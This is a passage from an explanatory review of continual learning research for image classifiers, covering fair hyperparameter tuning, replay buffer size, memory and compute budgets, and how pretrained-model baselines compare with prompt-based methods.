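| iCaRL | 46.09 | 40.24 | −5.85 |
| BiC | 58.22 | 39.65 | −18.57 |
| WA | 61.37 | 56.14 | −5.23 |
| PODNet | 62.62 | 61.33 | −1.29 |
| DER | 67.98 | 64.76 | −3.22 |
| FOSTER | 66.45 | 65.31 | −1.14 |
| MEMO | 64.64 | 50.58 | −14.06 |

Every method did worse when the tuning data were less similar, but the size of the drop didn't follow the order of publication. BiC, from 2019, dropped the most and FOSTER the least. This counts against the idea that newer methods generally depend more on their settings.

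### The same test with pretrained models

Cha and Cho also tested six methods that adapt a pretrained image model. L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt learn small additional inputs for the model. Adam-Adapter (unrelated to the Adam optimiser), RanPAC and EASE classify with prototypes. They tested the methods on CUB-200, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that image models tend to misclassify.

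Some tests here also used the same test classes with different tuning data. In the table, the test classes are 100 classes from ImageNet-R, split into ten tasks. The tuning classes are either the other 100 ImageNet-R classes or 100 bird species from CUB-200. All scores are final accuracy.

| Method | Tuned on ImageNet-R | Tuned on birds |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | 70.35 | 70.11 |
| DualPrompt | 69.97 | 68.29 |
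| CODA-Prompt | 72.17 | 70.35 |
| Adam-Adapter | 72.84 | 72.73 |
| RanPAC | 80.70 | 80.40 |
| EASE | 78.33 | 63.36 |

EASE drops from second place to last, while the others barely change. EASE also does worse in the reverse transfer, scoring 79.7% on 100 new bird species in ten tasks after tuning on ImageNet-R, compared with 85.9% after tuning on other birds. Its published results are therefore a good guide only for someone who can tune it on similar data.

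The three prompt methods also performed more similarly than their papers suggest. The papers had reported that each method improved on the one before it by 7 to 10 points on CUB-200. When the methods were tuned on other birds and then tested on 100 new bird species in 20 tasks, L2P scored 54.1%, DualPrompt 59.8% and CODA-Prompt 58.2%, so the newest method, CODA-Prompt, didn't beat DualPrompt.

RanPAC had the highest final accuracy in 15 of the 20 tests. In the other five, its standard deviation across class orders was between 16 and 32 points. The worst case was ImageNet-A split into 20 tasks, after tuning on ImageNet-R, where its final accuracy averaged 38.5% with a standard deviation of 31.1 points. Scores of about 64% on three class orders and close to zero on the other two would produce these figures. But its accuracy averaged over stages was 67.7% and varied by only 3.4 points, so the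 collapse must have come near the end of the sequence.

### Is 30 trials a fair search?

Methods with more hyperparameters may need more trials. Cha and Cho gave DER and FOSTER 30 random draws each, although the ranges they list allow about 25,000 distinct combinations for DER and about 50 million for FOSTER. Thirty draws have a 79% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations, regardless of the total number, so the equal budget is less unfair than these counts suggest. It could still disadvantage methods with more hyperparameters, because accuracy may vary more within the best 5% when many hyperparameters have to be right at once.

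The search may have been too small for the newer methods. On the ImageNet tuning classes, FOSTER's published settings reached a final accuracy of 60.7%, while the best of the 30 random settings reached 58.4%. For MEMO, the figures were 59.6% and 57.9%. The searched settings had better averages over stages, but the published settings were about half a point ahead for both methods on the harmonic mean that Cha and Cho used for selection. The search helped older methods much more, raising final accuracy by 14.6 points for BiC and 8.7 for PODNet. Some of the progress that newer papers report may therefore come from comparing against poorly tuned older methods.

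The number of hyperparameters can't fully explain these results, though, because RanPAC has one more than EASE in this search and transfers far better. Being hard to tune is a real disadvantage for someone who can run only 30 trials, but it doesn't show that the method itself is worse.

The code is another possible source of error. Cha and Cho ran all the methods without pretrained models in the PyCIL library and the others in PILOT, which avoids comparing methods across different implementations. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such comparisons as a widespread problem and argues that fragmented code makes it hard to tell whether a gain comes from the algorithm or from details of implementation and tuning. But an error in a shared library can put one method at a disadvantage. BEEF failed on some class orders even with its published settings, so badly transferred hyperparameters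 can't fully explain the failures.

Two-phase testing also assumes that the user knows roughly what the later tasks will look like. Cha and Cho kept the number of tasks and the number of classes per task the same in both phases, which they list as a limitation. A company that doesn't know how many products its system will have to recognise can't set up a matching tuning phase. It may also lack a similar dataset, and the results for EASE and MEMO show how much the choice of dataset can matter.

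### Is tuning on the first task enough?

Lee and colleagues found that fair tuning reduces performance much less than Cha and Cho's results suggest. They compared five ways of choosing hyperparameters for five replay methods, and none of these ways was consistently best. One was the usual search over the whole sequence, and another used only the first task. The other three chose new settings for each task, using validation data from that task, either alone or with some data from earlier tasks.

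In class-incremental tests where every task had the same number of classes, tuning hyperparameters on only the first task lowered final accuracy by a reported average of 0.62 points compared with tuning on the whole sequence. (The scores in the published tables give about 0.8, but iCaRL's scores for CORe50 repeat those for CIFAR-100, probably by mistake.) On sequences of 20 tasks with between two and ten classes each, the drop was 0.39 points. The choice of hyperparameters mattered, since DER++'s accuracy varied widely across settings, but the first task was a good guide to which settings would work.

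Because Lee and colleagues chose settings on validation data and reported accuracy on separate test data, these differences mostly reflect the benefit of seeing later tasks during tuning rather than luck on the test data. Some individual differences were larger than the average. On CORe50, DER++ (unrelated to DER) scored 51.9% after tuning on the whole sequence and 46.1% after tuning on the first task. Another replay method, ESMER, rose from 45.1% to 47.1%, overtaking DER++. DER++ had three hyperparameters to tune and ESMER had two.

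The two studies are compatible because their setups differed. Lee and colleagues tuned at most three hyperparameters per method, and their first task came from the same dataset as the rest. Cha and Cho searched many more hyperparameters and often changed the dataset. Fair tuning appears to lower performance only slightly for simple replay methods when early tasks resemble later ones, but it can lower performance a great deal if the method is more complex or the later tasks are different.

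Rankings can also change with choices that researchers don't usually treat as hyperparameters. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) compared five methods, including LwF, GEM and a version of EWC, while varying how much of the network was trainable. On all five datasets, the ranking depended strongly on this choice, even though the tests were task-incremental and mostly used simple images such as handwritten digits.

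### What researchers do now

Some recent work has adopted fairer protocols. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) follows Cha and Cho by choosing hyperparameters on half of the classes and testing on the other half over three task orders. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) cites them but uses a weaker version of their protocol, tuning every method on 10% of the first task's data and averaging over ten task orders. This keeps future tasks out of tuning but doesn't test whether the settings transfer to a new dataset. *Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025) tunes on roughly the first 20% of tasks, much as Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues did.

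The old practice is still common. *Anchor Behavior, Not Parameters* varied four hyperparameters one at a time on CIFAR-100, with a single run for each setting, and kept the values with the highest final average accuracy. A lucky score is most likely to affect the choice when each setting is run only once. *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (2026) reports separate tuning for every combination of dataset, task split and method, using 20% of the data for validation, on the grounds that very large and very small tasks probably need different settings. Liu and colleagues' results support this, but someone deploying the model would have to find those settings before seeing the tasks.

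## How much of a gain comes from stored examples and computation?

Methods differ in how many old examples they store, how much other memory they use and how long they train, so one can outperform another without having a better algorithm or better tuning. For example, GEM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises from 48.7% with 200 stored images to 65.4% with 5,120.

### How a replay buffer works

A replay buffer needs one rule for choosing which examples to keep and another for using them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divide the buffer's M places equally among the T tasks and keep the last M/T examples of each. If the number of tasks is unknown, each task's share shrinks as new tasks arrive. Another common rule, reservoir sampling, works without information about task boundaries. Once the buffer is full, it stores the nth example with probability M/n, replacing a random one already there. Every example seen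 so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer.

iCaRL chooses more deliberately. For each class, it looks for a few images whose average features are close to the average for the whole class. Chaudhry and colleagues compared this with random choice and with two rules that favour difficult images, either those near a boundary between classes or those the network is unsure about. iCaRL's rule gave the highest accuracy, but random choice was almost as good. The rule mattered a lot for plain fine-tuning with stored images and very little for methods that also penalise weight changes.

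Some buffers have a fixed total size, while others hold a fixed number of images per class. On CIFAR-100, a fixed total of 2,000 images allows 200 per class when the model has learned ten classes and 20 per class once it has learned all 100. Average incremental accuracy includes the early stages, so it favours a fixed total of 2,000 over a fixed 20 per class.

GEM uses its stored examples only to adjust conflicting updates. Unlike most replay methods, it doesn't train on them directly, because Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected the network to overfit to so few examples.

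### How buffer size changes the ranking

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM and iCaRL with four buffer sizes. The models trained in a single pass on CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks of five classes each, and were given the task identity of each test image. The table gives final average accuracy in percent.

| Stored images | 200 | 1,280 | 2,560 | 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 48.7 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 |
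| iCaRL | 43.6 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 50.8 |

The smallest buffer holds two images per class and the largest about 51, or a tenth of the training data. GEM beats iCaRL at every buffer size when both methods have the same buffer, but its lead grows from 5 points with the smallest to almost 15 with the largest. When the sizes differ, the ranking can reverse, as iCaRL with 1,280 images beats GEM with 200.

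With a large enough buffer of stored examples, a special method may not be needed. In Chaudhry and colleagues' class-incremental tests, RWalk and the other weight-regularisation methods did much better than fine-tuning when all of them stored ten images per class on MNIST or 25 on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning caught up at about 20 images per class on MNIST (0.4% of the training data) and about 200 on CIFAR-100 (40%).

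Chaudhry and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can relearn the old tasks at every stage if it has enough old images, but that incremental learning usually assumes a small, fixed buffer, which can't hold that many. The penalties are therefore useful on CIFAR-100 when 5% of the data is stored, but not when half of it is.

### What is the buffer worth on its own?

A method with a replay buffer learns from the stored examples and from all the data that passes through. Training a network on the stored examples alone can show how much they contribute. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020), short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", turned this test into a baseline.

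The sampler has k places and aims for the same number of examples from each class. When an example arrives, it works as follows:

1. If the example's class is new, or has fewer than k divided by the number of classes so far, the sampler stores the example. Otherwise it ignores it.
2. If the buffer is already full, the sampler first deletes a random example from the largest class.

If the buffer has room for 1,000 images and ten classes arrive two at a time, it holds 500 images per class after the first pair, 250 after the second and 100 at the end. When someone asks for predictions, GDumb trains a new network from scratch on the buffer. For task-incremental tests, it ignores the outputs for classes outside the task. It carries nothing over from one network to the next, so it retains only what is in the buffer.

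Prabhu, Torr and Dokania ran GDumb with the same untuned training settings on every test and compared it with published methods on the tests those methods had used. The table shows some of these comparisons. ER-MIR is a version of experience replay that picks the stored examples on which the model's predictions are most likely to get worse after the next update.

| Test | Stored images | GDumb (%) | Comparison (%) |
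|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, class-incremental, single pass | 500 | 91.9 | ER-MIR 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10, class-incremental, single pass | 200 | 35.0 | ER-MIR 29.8 |
| CIFAR-10, class-incremental, single pass | 1,000 | 61.3 | ER-MIR 49.3 |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, class-incremental, many passes | 2,000 | 24.1 | iCaRL 42.9, BiC 46.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes and then one at a time (average over stages) | 1,000 rising to 2,000 | 58.4 | BiC 47.1, PODNet 61.4 |
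| Tiny ImageNet, task-incremental, many passes | 4,500 | 45.5 | iCaRL 48.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, task-incremental, many passes | 9,000 | 57.3 | iCaRL 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100, task-incremental, single pass | 1,105 | 60.3 | Experience replay 68.5 |

The CIFAR-10 results reflect worst on the field. ER-MIR stored 1,000 images and also saw every other training image once, yet it scored 12 points lower than a network that saw only the 1,000 stored images. Any benefit from the additional images was too small to offset the disadvantage of ER-MIR's training method.

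However, GDumb could train on its stored images many times, while the other methods in this test had one pass through the stream. On every dataset except MNIST, it also used CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another to vary the training examples. Some of its lead may come from these advantages. More updates alone don't seem to explain all of it, since making five updates per batch instead of one raised ER-MIR only from 47.6% to 49.3%.

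The fourth row shows the opposite result. With the same 2,000 images, iCaRL scored almost 19 points higher than GDumb, and BiC almost 23. Both methods made many passes over each task, so they could learn far more from images they later had to discard. When the classes arrived one at a time after a large first task, GDumb beat BiC and iCaRL but not the best version of PODNet. On Tiny ImageNet, doubling the buffer moved GDumb from three points behind iCaRL to seven ahead, although GDumb used a different network there.

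Prabhu, Torr and Dokania conclude that their results raise concerns about progress in continual learning. That is fair for the single-pass, class-incremental tests, where many methods failed to beat GDumb, a baseline trained from scratch on only the stored examples. It doesn't hold for every benchmark in their paper. It also doesn't hold for CLEAR, where the same classes return every year and experience replay beat GDumb by more than ten points.

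*GDumb*'s results are sometimes used to support broader claims than the paper makes. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) interprets *GDumb* as a claim about forgetting, namely that methods needn't preserve what they learned from past examples if training on the latest buffer recovers the same performance. That claim doesn't cover the quality of the features, which the 2024 paper tests separately. It reports that features computed from raw pixels by a random, untrained function consistently beat those learned by deep networks in single-pass continual learning.

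The main objection to GDumb is that it has to retrain whenever someone needs up-to-date predictions. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania report that this takes 60 seconds, compared with 105 for fine-tuning, 250 for EWC and 449 for A-GEM, even though GDumb ran on a slower graphics card. But 60 seconds is the time to train one network at one point in the sequence. Predictions at ten points would require training ten networks, which could take up to ten minutes. *FETCH* (2024), which builds on GDumb, keeps its sampler but uses a fixed encoder and retrains only the head after each task. It also compresses the stored data, because raw images take up space and licences or privacy rules may forbid keeping them.

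### Counting networks as memory

Old images aren't the only thing a method can store. DER's extra backbones take up memory too, but researchers usually compare it with methods that keep one backbone and the same number of images. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, argue that this is unfair and convert the extra backbones into images. The network they use for CIFAR-100, a ResNet-32, has 463,504 parameters of four bytes each. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values of one byte each, or 3,072 bytes. So one backbone takes the space of

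463,504 × 4 / 3,072 ≈ 603 images.

After ten tasks, DER has nine more backbones than iCaRL, and these use the memory of more than 5,400 images. When Zhou and colleagues let iCaRL use that much extra memory for images, its average accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. For ImageNet, where both the images and the network are larger, one ResNet-18 backbone uses as much memory as 297 images.

They compared methods over a range of memory budgets. The smallest had room for one ResNet-32 and the usual buffer, and the largest for ten ResNet-32s and the buffer, 23.5 MB in total. At small budgets, DER had to use a much smaller network so that ten copies would fit. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-100 divided by memory, in percentage points per megabyte. All methods in a column use the same amount of memory, so the most accurate has the highest number.

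| Method | What it stores | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | One network, images | 7.68 | 2.97 |
| iCaRL | One network, images | 8.32 | 3.00 |
| WA | One network, images | 8.57 | 2.95 |
| DER | One network per task, images | 7.05 | 2.97 |
| MEMO | Shared early layers, later layers per task, images | 7.18 | 3.06 |

With the largest budget, all five methods score between 69% and 72%, and DER does no better than plain replay. With the smallest budget, DER comes last. On ImageNet-100, DER outperforms the single-network methods, and the area under its curve of accuracy against memory is 5% larger than WA's and 15% larger than iCaRL's. Zhou and colleagues conclude that DER's lead is much smaller than the ten points or more reported in its original paper.

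MEMO's developers found that the early layers of DER's backbones end up very similar, so MEMO shares those layers, copies only the later ones for each task, and uses the saved memory to store more images. It came first on seven of the eight measures in their tests. In Cha and Cho's tests, DER usually beat MEMO, but they let each method store the same number of images and didn't account for DER's larger network.

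The exchange rate of 603 images per backbone depends on how the parameters and images are stored. Storing each parameter in two bytes instead of four would halve it to about 302, and compressing the images would raise it. Counting bytes also leaves out the computation needed to use the model, since DER has to run every backbone on every new image. It is still much fairer than ignoring the memory that the extra backbones use.

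In their LibContinual library, Li and colleagues extended the same idea to more kinds of storage. Their budget counts the megabytes a method uses for everything it keeps besides its backbone, including images, features, copies of old networks, added parameters and prompts.

For networks trained from scratch, more memory usually meant higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 MB to 91.4% with 100 MB. A 100 MB buffer used nearly all for uncompressed images would hold about 32,500 of the 50,000 training images, so iCaRL was close to joint training at that size. WA reached only 82.3% with about the same memory.

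Pretrained models needed much less additional memory, and more of it often didn't help. On CIFAR-100, RanPAC scored 90.6% with 16 MB. On Tiny ImageNet, its score rose only from 88.3% to 89.6% when its memory grew from 16 MB to 439 MB. L2P used more than 440 MB and scored below CODA-Prompt on all four datasets, although CODA-Prompt used less than 4% as much memory. These budgets exclude the backbone because Li and colleagues wanted to compare the methods, not the networks they start from. The budgets therefore suit comparisons between methods that use the same pretrained model, but they understate how much memory a pretrained model uses relative to a small network trained from scratch.

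### Larger buffers also buy more training

In the usual protocol, a model makes a fixed number of passes over the new data and the buffer together. A larger buffer then means more updates as well as more old examples. Suppose there are ten tasks of equal size, and the buffer keeps a fraction κ of all earlier data. Stage k trains on one task's worth of new data and κ(k − 1) tasks' worth of old data. Over the whole sequence, one pass per stage comes to

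10 + 45κ

tasks' worth of data. On CIFAR-100, storing 20 images per class gives κ = 0.04 and a total of 11.8. Storing 200 per class gives 28, and storing everything gives 55. An experiment that increases the buffer from 20 to 200 images per class therefore also increases training by a factor of 2.4. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, measured this on CIFAR-100 and found that training time grew in proportion to memory.

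An experimenter can separate the effect of stored examples from that of computation by fixing the number of updates. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) did this and removed the limit on storage. Every example could be stored, but the fixed number of updates allowed training on only some of them.

The test started with a ResNet-50 network pretrained on 1.2 million images from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, all of which stayed in memory. Another 1.2 million images from 1,000 new classes then arrived in 20 steps of 60,000. At each step, the model could make 400 updates with 1,500 images each, or 600,000 images in total. That was enough to train on at most 40% of the 1.5 million images in memory by step 5, and at most a quarter of the images in memory by step 20. In one version, the new classes arrived in order, and in another, all the new images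 arrived in random order.

A third test used 580,000 photographs of landmarks, in 10,788 classes, ordered by upload date. The budget was 100 updates per step. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues had no validation set for the landmarks, so they used the hyperparameters from ImageNet, which also prevented any method from gaining from tuning on the test sequence.

The baseline trained on stored examples, with an equal number from each class, and did nothing else to prevent forgetting. Methods that needed more computation per update got fewer updates. Distillation runs the old network as well as the new one, so it got two thirds as many updates as the baseline. Methods that search the memory for the most useful examples got half as many. The table shows average accuracy over the 20 steps, in percent.

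| Data stream | Plain replay | One of the best distillation methods |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new images in random order | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| ImageNet, new classes in order | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| Landmarks by date | 35.7 | 26.4 |

None of the four distillation losses beat plain replay on any stream. Choosing examples by a computationally intensive search did worse than choosing them at random, because it left time for only half as many updates. Training on the newest examples alone took little computation, but the model completely forgot the original ImageNet classes. Methods that correct the head needed almost no extra computation, so they kept the full training budget, but none was consistently better than the baseline.

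Distillation seems to have been given slightly too few updates. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues assume that running a network forwards takes half as much computation as the backward pass that computes the gradients. An ordinary update includes both, so also running the old network forwards adds one third to the computation. Distillation should then get three quarters as many updates as ordinary training, or 300 instead of 267. Their calculation for the search methods does use one third. An extra 33 updates might account for some of the one-point differences on ImageNet, but they are unlikely to close a nine-point gap on the landmarks.

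Results with different landmark budgets support the main conclusion. Distillation finished 11.4 points behind plain replay with 40 updates per step and 3.9 points behind with 400. Dividing the stream into 50 or 200 steps, with the same total number of updates, didn't change the result. Distillation apparently needs more training than these budgets allow.

These experiments don't show that the same methods fail with a small buffer. Distillation was meant to replace missing old data, and here no data were missing. Corrections to the head were meant to remove recency bias, which is probably weak when most of the training examples are old. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues say that existing methods are better suited to limited memory than to limited computation.

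GDumb also depends on having no limit on computation. Researchers have called it "degenerate but well-performing" and blamed benchmarks that don't limit how long a method can train at each step.

### When the data don't wait

Benchmarks usually hold back new data until the model has finished training. But on a service such as Instagram, new posts keep arriving, and a model that checks them for hate speech has to use what it has learned so far. If training takes too long, the new data pile up.

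In real-time evaluation, data arrives at a fixed speed, so a slow method has to skip examples. Suppose a new batch arrives in the time fine-tuning needs for one update. In *GDumb*'s timings, A-GEM takes 4.3 times as long as fine-tuning and GEM takes 50 times as long. A-GEM would then learn from about one batch in four, and GEM from one in 50. Both would also make predictions with an older model. In an ordinary single-pass benchmark, all three methods would train on every batch, so their scores wouldn't reflect the difference in speed.

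Running times are hard to compare because they depend on the hardware, the network and the quality of the code. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found GEM faster than EWC in their digit experiments, taking 77 seconds on permuted MNIST compared with 179 for EWC, but in *GDumb*, EWC took 250 seconds and GEM took 5,238. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues count updates instead of seconds for this reason. That makes a comparison easier to reproduce, but it requires an estimate of how much computation each method's update takes, and their figure for distillation shows that such estimates can be wrong. At about the same time, Ghunaim and colleagues proposed real-time evaluation in a setting that also limits memory, so a slow method can't store the examples it missed and return to them later.

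### Are small buffers realistic?

The main argument against small buffers is that storage costs much less than computation. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues put the price of cloud storage at two cents per gigabyte per month. At that price, storing the 33 GB they list for ImageNet costs 66 cents a month, while training a continual learning method on it costs about $500. Cho and colleagues similarly put a terabyte of storage at less than $25 a month and a machine with eight A100 graphics processors at more than $30 an hour. If the aim is to save money, benchmarks should limit training rather than storage.

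Keeping the buffer small also saves little memory on a device. The usual buffer of 2,000 CIFAR images takes about 6 MB, the same as 3.3 copies of ResNet-32, and a device that trains the network must store gradients as well as weights. The calculation is different for larger images and other kinds of data, such as Bosch's sensor readings.

Privacy is a stronger reason for limiting storage. Li and colleagues point out that regulations often forbid companies to keep raw user data for long, and Zhou and colleagues cite privacy as one reason to limit access to old data. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues reply that a small buffer doesn't solve the problem. If a law requires a company to delete someone's photograph, the company can't keep it as one of the 20 examples in the buffer. Even deleting every photograph may not be enough, because trained networks retain information about their training data.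 Researchers have reconstructed many training images from a network's weights alone, so the law might require the network to forget the data too.

This is a good argument against using privacy to justify a buffer of 20 images per class, but it doesn't justify keeping everything. A hospital that has to delete its records after a few months can't use a method that needs all of them, however cheap the disks are. The relevant benchmark for that hospital allows no stored examples, or deletes them after a fixed time. For a company that owns its data and may keep it, the relevant benchmark is one that limits computation.

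### What happens when memory is abundant?

Cho and colleagues studied the range between a small buffer and full retraining. They call memory sufficient when the stored examples represent each old task well, even if they don't include all of its data. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, forgetting was substantially lower once the buffer held about 200 images per class. At that size, plain replay was more accurate than more elaborate methods and took much less time to train. Seven years earlier, Chaudhry and colleagues had found that fine-tuning with stored images catches up with other methods at the same buffer size, although they used older methods and a different network.

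As the buffer grew, however, accuracy on new tasks fell. One reason may be that new examples make up a smaller share of the training data. The tenth task adds 5,000 new images, which make up 74% of the training data when 20 images are stored for each of the 90 old classes, 22% when 200 are stored per class, and 10% when all the old data is kept.

Cho and colleagues argue that this also makes the updates smaller. If λ is the share of new data, the average gradient is

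g = λ g_new + (1 − λ) g_old.

They suggest that g becomes short because g_new and g_old point in nearly the same direction when the old data resemble the new, but that would make their average, g, longer. It can be short if g_old is close to zero, which is likely just after the model has finished learning the old tasks. In that case g is about λ g_new. With all the old data in the buffer, the first updates on the tenth task would be only a tenth as large as with new data alone, at least under plain gradient descent.

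A larger buffer reduces recency bias, so accuracy on new classes would fall even if the model learned their features equally well. Lower accuracy on new tasks therefore doesn't prove that the model has become worse at learning.

The training loss is better evidence. With all the old data available, a network that continued from its previous weights reduced its loss more slowly than one that started each task with new weights. Recency bias can't easily explain this difference, because both networks trained on the same mixture of old and new images. The result also agrees with Dohare and colleagues' finding that a network trained from scratch eventually overtakes one that has kept learning on CIFAR-100.

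Training from scratch for every task restores the ability to learn, but it gives up the savings in computation that continual learning is supposed to provide. Cho and colleagues therefore propose resetting only some of the weights. After a few passes over a new task, their method, Weight Space Consolidation, ranks the parameters by the size and consistency of their recent gradients and moves the least active ones back towards earlier values. It also keeps a running average of the weights during training, which is meant to make the result more stable. They report that it matches or beats the best existing methods while using about as much computation as plain replay, which is between a quarter and a third of what those methods use.

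## What do the benchmarks measure when the model is pretrained?

A network that learns CIFAR-100 from scratch has to learn both useful features and which classes they belong to. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million photographs in some 21,000 classes, starts with most of those features. Before the first task, its features for otters, chairs and bridges may already differ enough for a simple rule to separate them. It still has to learn which label goes with which features, but this may not require changing the backbone.

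Many image benchmarks now start from a pretrained network, usually ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 84 million parameters. It divides each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and summarises the image in 768 features.

### Classifying by averages

Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, tested how far a model can get if the network never trains on the tasks. Their baseline classifies by the nearest prototype, in four steps:

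1. Freeze the pretrained network h.
2. When class k arrives, compute the features h(x) of its n training images and average them: μₖ = (1/n) Σ h(x).
3. Store the average and discard the images.
4. Give each test image the label of the class with the nearest average, which is the k that minimises ‖h(x) − μₖ‖.

Each average depends only on the images of its own class. The averages are therefore the same in any task order, as McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RanPAC*. The network also can't forget its features, because its weights never change.

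Accuracy on old classes can still fall through class overshadowing, in which some old images are closer to a new class's average than to their own class's. The order in which classes are added doesn't change the final mistakes, so final accuracy is the same for every order and every division into tasks. But average incremental accuracy and forgetting scores can vary, because they also use results from earlier stages, when there were fewer classes.

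### Comparison with prompt-based methods

L2P (Learning to Prompt) also freezes the network but trains a pool of prompts, which are vectors added to the sequence of image patches. Each prompt has a key. The frozen network first computes an image's features, L2P picks the prompts whose keys are closest to those features, and the network processes the image again with those prompts added. Training adjusts the prompts, the keys and the head. The method is meant to use different prompts for different tasks, so that new tasks don't overwrite old ones. DualPrompt adds prompts that all tasks share, and CODA-Prompt mixes its prompts with learned weights instead of picking a few.

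On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Janson and colleagues' averages scored 83.7% and L2P 83.8%. L2P led by 6.0 points on ImageNet-R and by 1.3 points on a sequence of five datasets that includes digits, letters and clothes. The averages led by 4.9 points on CORe50.

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2023) ran a similar baseline, SimpleCIL, on seven datasets in *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models*. SimpleCIL compares features by the angle between them instead of the distance. The table shows final accuracy in percent. Every method uses the same pretrained network.

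| Dataset (number of tasks) | L2P | DualPrompt | CODA-Prompt | SimpleCIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (20) | 79.93 | 81.15 | 81.96 | 81.26 |
| ImageNet-R (40) | 59.22 | 55.22 | 55.08 | 54.55 |
| ImageNet-A (20) | 38.48 | 42.68 | 36.47 | 49.44 |
| CUB-200 (20) | 56.25 | 66.54 | 73.37 | 86.73 |
| ObjectNet (20) | 52.19 | 49.33 | 53.29 | 53.59 |
| OmniBenchmark (10) | 64.69 | 65.52 | 68.09 | 73.15 |
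| VTAB (5) | 77.10 | 81.23 | 83.02 | 84.38 |

SimpleCIL came first on five of the seven datasets without training the network on any of them. It was last only on ImageNet-R.

### Better classifiers for the same features

Plain averages waste some of the information in the features. The averages of different classes tend to resemble one another, because many features are high or low for all classes together. McDonnell and colleagues correct for this, and they also expand the features first. RanPAC multiplies the 768 features f by a fixed random matrix W to get 10,000 numbers, then applies a nonlinear function φ:

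h = φ(Wᵀf).

The nonlinearity creates combinations of features, which can make classes easier to separate with a linear rule. Without it, the expansion brought no benefit. RanPAC then keeps two running sums over all training images,

G = Σ hhᵀ and C = Σ hyᵀ,

where y is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The head's weights are (G + λI)⁻¹C, and λ limits their size. This is the exact solution to a standard regression on all the data so far, and since sums don't depend on order, neither does the result.

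The full method also trains a small set of added parameters on the first task and then freezes them, so this step does depend on task order. McDonnell and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributed, using ten tasks for every dataset except VTAB, which had five. The Cars dataset covers 196 car models.

| Method, final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | CUB-200 | VTAB | Cars |
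|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODA-Prompt | 86.3 | 75.5 | 44.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 43.2 |
| Class averages | 83.4 | 61.2 | 49.3 | 85.1 | 88.4 | 37.7 |
| With correction | 87.0 | 67.6 | 54.4 | 86.8 | 91.9 | 62.2 |
| With correction and random projection | 89.0 | 71.8 | 58.2 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 66.0 |
| Full RanPAC | 92.2 | 77.9 | 62.4 | 90.3 | 92.2 | 77.5 |
| Joint training of the whole network | 93.8 | 86.6 | 70.8 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 86.9 |

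With the correction and the random projection, a network whose weights never changed beat CODA-Prompt on every dataset here except ImageNet-R. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because CODA-Prompt's scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R come from its original paper.

*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* also tests pretrained features, in much longer sequences that start with two classes and add one at a time. Its classifier uses the frozen features with a similar correction but no random projection. It scored 86.8% on CIFAR-100 and 88.5% on CUB-200, while the prompt methods scored far lower. The paper's explanation is that prompts trained on one or two classes don't help tell later classes apart.

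The collapse may have a simpler cause. Prompt methods usually ignore the outputs for other tasks' classes during training. When a task has only one class, that class always gets a probability of 1, so the classification loss is zero and the model learns nothing. If the methods were trained this way here, the test shows that they can't learn with one class per task, but it is little evidence of how they handle long sequences in general.

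### Do the prompts do what they are meant to do?

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models*, checked whether different images get different prompts. They scored how similar the selected prompts were, on a scale where 100 means that every test image gets the same one. The score was below 30 before training. After training on CIFAR-100, it was 97 for L2P, 93 for DualPrompt and almost 100 for CODA-Prompt.

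Thede and colleagues replaced the network that selects prompts with one fine-tuned on all the tasks together, which should distinguish the tasks much more easily, but CODA-Prompt's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 86.2% to 79.8%. When they removed selection from L2P, its accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5%. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) reports similar selection failures in newer methods and on more datasets.

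Thede and colleagues then built a baseline, OnlyPrompt, that trains a single prompt for all tasks. It has about 770 trainable parameters besides the head, compared with 46,000 for L2P and 150,000 for CODA-Prompt. It averaged 69.4% over nine datasets, compared with 65.8% for L2P and 66.3% for CODA-Prompt. Accuracy was low when the prompt was too small, because the model barely adapted, and when it was too large, because the model forgot more. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, prompts with about 190 to 19,000 parameters worked well. Much of the success of prompt methods seems to come from changing the model very little, whatever rule they use to choose prompts.

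### Why these datasets?

Zhou and colleagues call it meaningless to test a network on ImageNet after pretraining it on ImageNet-21K. CIFAR-100 has a milder version of the same problem. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) found that 389 of the 1,000 classes in the standard ImageNet set were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet.

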